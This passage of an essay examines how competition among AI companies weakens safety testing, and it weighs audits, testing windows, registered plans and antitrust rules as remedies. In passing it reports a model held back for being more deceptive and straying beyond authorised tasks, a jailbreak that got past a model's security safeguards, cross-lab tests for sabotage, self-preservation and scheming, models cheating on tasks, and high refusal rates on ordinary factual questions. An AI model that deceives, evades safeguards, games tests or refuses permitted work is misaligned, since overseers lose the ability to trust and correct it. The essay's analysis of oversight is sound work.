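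Both arguments are reasonable up to a point. A pause by one company might achieve little, and OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than its rival limits how far it can follow. But if every developer reasons this way, one company's lapse can loosen the rules for all of them. A clause like OpenAI's also changes what it means to call safeguards "adequate". The word used to refer to a fixed standard, but under such a clause a reader may need to know what competitors have released to interpret it. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

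### Launches that waited

Safety tests can still stop a launch when competition is intense. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cited a Wall Street Journal account that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI made this decision weeks after four companies had launched models within three days, when it had strong competitive reasons to go ahead.

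The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem, and he wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. The earlier delay to the first GPT-6 Astra was over its hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026).

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes two other delays, both caused by the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government barred non-US citizens from using it. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone. Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak that bypassed the model's safeguards against searching for security weaknesses. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers no more help than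 other public models did. It worked with the government on a system to detect such jailbreak attempts, and restored the model on 1 July.

If the reports are right, an outside company found a jailbreak within days of the launch that earlier tests had missed or had not counted as serious. Mowshowitz doubts that it was very dangerous. He writes that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to fix some code, and that a model that can repair security weaknesses must also be able to find them.

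The government stepped in earlier with GPT-5.6, and OpenAI limited the model to trusted partners from 26 June until the public launch on 9 July. Both companies complied but asked for a predictable process, and that demand has since grown into proposals for mandatory waits. The two restrictions overlapped, so neither company lost customers to its main rival for long.

The limited release to partners gave outsiders time to examine safeguards that were already in use. Before the release, OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters so that SecureBio could measure what the model knew. SecureBio tested the safeguards after partners had access. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol answered 99 percent of the harmless biology questions but refused only 66 percent of the high-risk ones, whereas the best models refuse more than 90 percent.

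## Measures that reduce the damage, and the evidence for them

Journals, companies and governments have tried or proposed several ways to limit the harm from racing. Some reduce the advantage of coming first. Others stop claimants from choosing which results to publish, guarantee time for checks, or have someone else do the checking. Scientists have several years of experience with some of these measures, but most of the measures for AI are new or still proposals.

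### Paying the runner-up

Scoop protection reduces the advantage of publishing first. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* began to consider papers whose main finding a rival had already published, provided they were submitted within six months of the rival's paper. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* reports that eLife and the other PLOS journals also offer scoop protection. The limit keeps out copycats because few teams could repeat a rival's work and write it up that quickly.

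Hill and Stein's data suggest that changes at journals could help, because papers that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations than the winners overall, but only 4 percent fewer when both appeared in the same journal. Suppose all journals ignored who came first, so that losers kept 96 percent of the credit instead of 79 percent. In the worked example where a rival is certain to exist, each team would then work for 2.1 years instead of 1.4. Quality would rise from 0.75 to 0.88, close to the 0.91 that a team without a rival reaches.

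The change would work only if scientists knew about it. In the same example, teams that feared losing 59 percent of the credit stopped work at a quality of 0.52. Convincing them that the real loss is 21 percent would therefore raise quality more than removing most of that loss would. It would cost little, but no trial has yet shown that scientists take more time once they learn the real figures.

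No good public evidence shows how many authors have used scoop protection or whether it made their work more careful. The six-month limit may also exclude some of the best second papers. Structural biologists who learned before finishing that they had been scooped took over a year longer than others who were scooped, but tended to write fuller papers. A longer limit would cover more of these papers, but also papers by people who started only after reading the first one.

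Nobody can offer AI companies the same protection, because customers decide how much a model that launches second will earn.

### Fixing the plan before the result

In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the authors collect any data. If it approves the plan, it promises to publish the result whatever it is, so authors have much less opportunity to select flattering results. The promise normally holds even if a rival publishes first, so the format also protects authors from being scooped. Writing the plan adds set-up time to every study, and in Tiokhin's simulation longer set-up times favoured larger samples.

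Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

Researchers choose whether to use registered reports, so they may use them mainly for ideas they doubt. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 repeated earlier studies, but these replications explain little of the gap, since only half of the other 30 had positive results.

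The choice of format cannot explain the 96 percent either. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, studies with 90 percent power would have supported only 90 percent of them, and most psychology studies have less power than that. Many negative results must therefore have gone unpublished or been turned into positive ones. It is unclear how far the share would fall if everyone had to use registered reports. It might settle well above 44 percent if authors now save the format for their riskiest ideas.

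More negative results do not prove that the positive ones are more reliable. The direct test is to repeat the studies. In the best-known attempt, Protzko and colleagues (2023) reported that findings replicated very well when laboratories used large samples and registered their plans in advance. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the authors had not registered the analyses behind its main claim.

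Before seeing any scores, an AI company could similarly announce which benchmarks and harness it will use and how many runs it will do. This need not delay a launch, and it would stop the company from quoting the best of 27 versions as if it had tested only one. But a benchmark run may take only a few hours, so a company could test in private first and register the plan afterwards. Outsiders could rule this out only by running the test themselves.

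### Taking the measurement away from the claimant

An independent tester can run every model in the same harness and publish all the scores. This would have prevented most of the confusion over AutomationBench and DeepSWE in September 2026. It also helps counter exaggeration. For example, Epoch AI found that the released version of o3 scored far below the figure OpenAI had announced.

Hidden questions protect a test from memorisation, but keeping them hidden is difficult. OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath problems that Epoch used and had access to most of them, but Epoch disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3's score. Epoch kept about 50 problems hidden from OpenAI. On a test of that size, a score of 25 percent has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so the hidden problems could reveal a heavily inflated score but could easily miss one inflated by five points. Testers also have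 to send their questions to the company's computers, so a test is fully secret only until its first use.

Rivals have the skill and computing power to test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, willingness to help with misuse, and signs of sabotage or self-preservation. It found that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on jailbreaks, conflicting instructions, scheming and invented facts. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time but made few mistakes when they did answer.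 OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

Both companies published results that favoured their competitor, so the exercise was more than advertising. It is still weak evidence that rivals would generally check each other fairly. Both knew that the public would be watching a first attempt, and both were testing models that were already on sale. In a regular exchange, each might go easy on the other in the hope of the same treatment, or exaggerate the problems it found if more money were at stake. A company also knows best how to prompt its own models, so it could unintentionally make a rival's models look worse.

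Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because no company is likely to hand a rival its next model weeks before launch. Tests like these can therefore speed up correction but cannot improve the claims customers read on launch day. They also depend on the permission of the company under test. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of use, though it said it would still allow safety testing. A neutral body that ran tests designed by rivals could use their expertise without showing them an unreleased model.

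### Guaranteeing time

A minimum testing window addresses the other part of the third premise, that people who fear a rival stop sooner. The EU's Code of Practice already treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order allowing the US government to examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release. Newsday (2026) reports that the examination can last up to a month and that developers may decline to take part.

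An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) cites a consultant's account that the president delayed signing that version after objections from the industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks. A voluntary month is least likely to help in a close race, when it matters most, because companies then have the strongest reason to decline.

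Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that a company with a much stronger model be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, but opposes a general pause.

Amodei's wait applies to using a model for research inside the company, so it would not by itself give evaluators more time before a launch. It could help them indirectly by slowing development. METR, for example, needs time between models to design tasks that the next model cannot cheat on.

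In *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Axios reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. This objection is stronger against risk assessments, which may cost a small company nearly as much as a large one and would then protect the leaders from new competitors. It is weaker against a wait that begins only when a company has a much stronger model, because that mainly affects the leaders themselves. Amodei's company might still profit from the plan, but that isn't evidence about whether evaluators would do better work with more time.

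Extra days of testing do not help if testers spend them on a version that differs from the one released. A company could start the testing period by handing over an early version and keep changing it until launch, much as OpenAI kept changing GPT-5.5's safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute had broken them. A useful rule would restart at least part of the period after a major change. It would also have to require tests for new problems, since more of the same tests would not have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

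### Outside audits

Auditing addresses the fourth premise, that readers cannot see a claim's weaknesses when it is published. Auditors examine what a company keeps secret and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify AI companies' safety and security claims with "deep, secure access to non-public information", which could include a model's internal workings, training records and interviews with staff.

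The proposal has four assurance levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as an early goal for the most advanced ones. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels.

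Audits also go out of date. A company may change a model or its safeguards within days, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. Otherwise a company that launches every few weeks could keep advertising an audit of a model it no longer sells.

Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of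 their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less.

A pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a conclusion about an AI model's intentions, so the effect in AI could be smaller. The experiment is still good evidence for separating auditors' income from the companies they judge. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a non-profit body to oversee auditors under government-approved standards.

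The first large trial is about to begin. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until a meeting with officials on 3 December, when the companies agreed to those listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

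| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

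Stan points out that none of the deadlines requires the auditors to finish. According to Gan, the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the results. The deadlines also do not specify who counts as independent, who may choose or dismiss an auditor, or how much the auditor will see.

People who sell audits have noticed these gaps. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a "giant loophole" in the accord. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules that stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both auditors' firms could gain business from such rules, but the worry is reasonable. An auditor who checks less can charge less and finish sooner, so without standards, auditors could start racing each other too.

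Even good audits under the accord may do little to make most published claims more reliable. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could confirm that such controls work without looking at a benchmark table or the biological tests in a system card.

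### Why a rule for one company may only shift the race

Suppose the loser in the two-team worked example gets half as much credit as the winner. Without any rule, both teams would publish after ten months with a quality of 0.57. If a rule forces one team to work for 2.4 years before publishing, the other can work for 1.9 years and still be certain to win, so its quality rises to 0.85. Both teams' results improve, but the team under the rule always loses the race. Its expected payoff falls by about 8 percent, while the other team's rises by 80 percent.

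If there is a third team that the rule does not bind, the two free teams race each other as before and publish after ten months. The bound team publishes its better result more than a year later, when people have already used the other teams' results. AI has more than two serious competitors, so the three-team example is more realistic.

Gan reaches a similar conclusion about the risk of a catastrophe. In a model with three companies, the chance of a catastrophe is 75 percent when all three race. If one slows to the pace that is best for all three together, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on stronger AI models only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If all three have to slow to that pace, the risk falls to 6 percent. The probabilities are assumptions chosen for illustration, but the comparison explains why companies ask for rules that also bind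 their competitors.

### What antitrust law allows rivals to agree

Companies could agree on such rules among themselves, but antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. American courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal almost automatically. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

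Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways for AI companies to cooperate, including testing one another's models, reporting incidents, setting standards and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold. Courts would probably judge shared tests and standards by the rule of reason, as long as the companies did not also exchange prices or launch plans. A joint pause is legally riskier because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead adds that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating even when it is legal.

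If AI companies agreed to delay their launches because racing weakens safety tests, safety may be a poor defence against an antitrust claim. The US Supreme Court rejected much the same argument in 1978 from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to hurried and dangerous work. The court ruled that nobody can justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

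In September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals coordinate a slowdown. A few days later, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to Godoy (2026) in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In March, another official had said it was a blessing that one company's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026) want safety talks to go ahead under other arrangements, but they call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

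Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned agreement. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

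AI companies could probably agree now on a common test harness, a standard format for safety results and a shared set of hidden tests. These would make claims easier to compare and check, but each company would still decide how long to test before a launch. A common waiting period would carry less legal risk if a government imposed it than if the companies agreed on it themselves, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together for such a rule.
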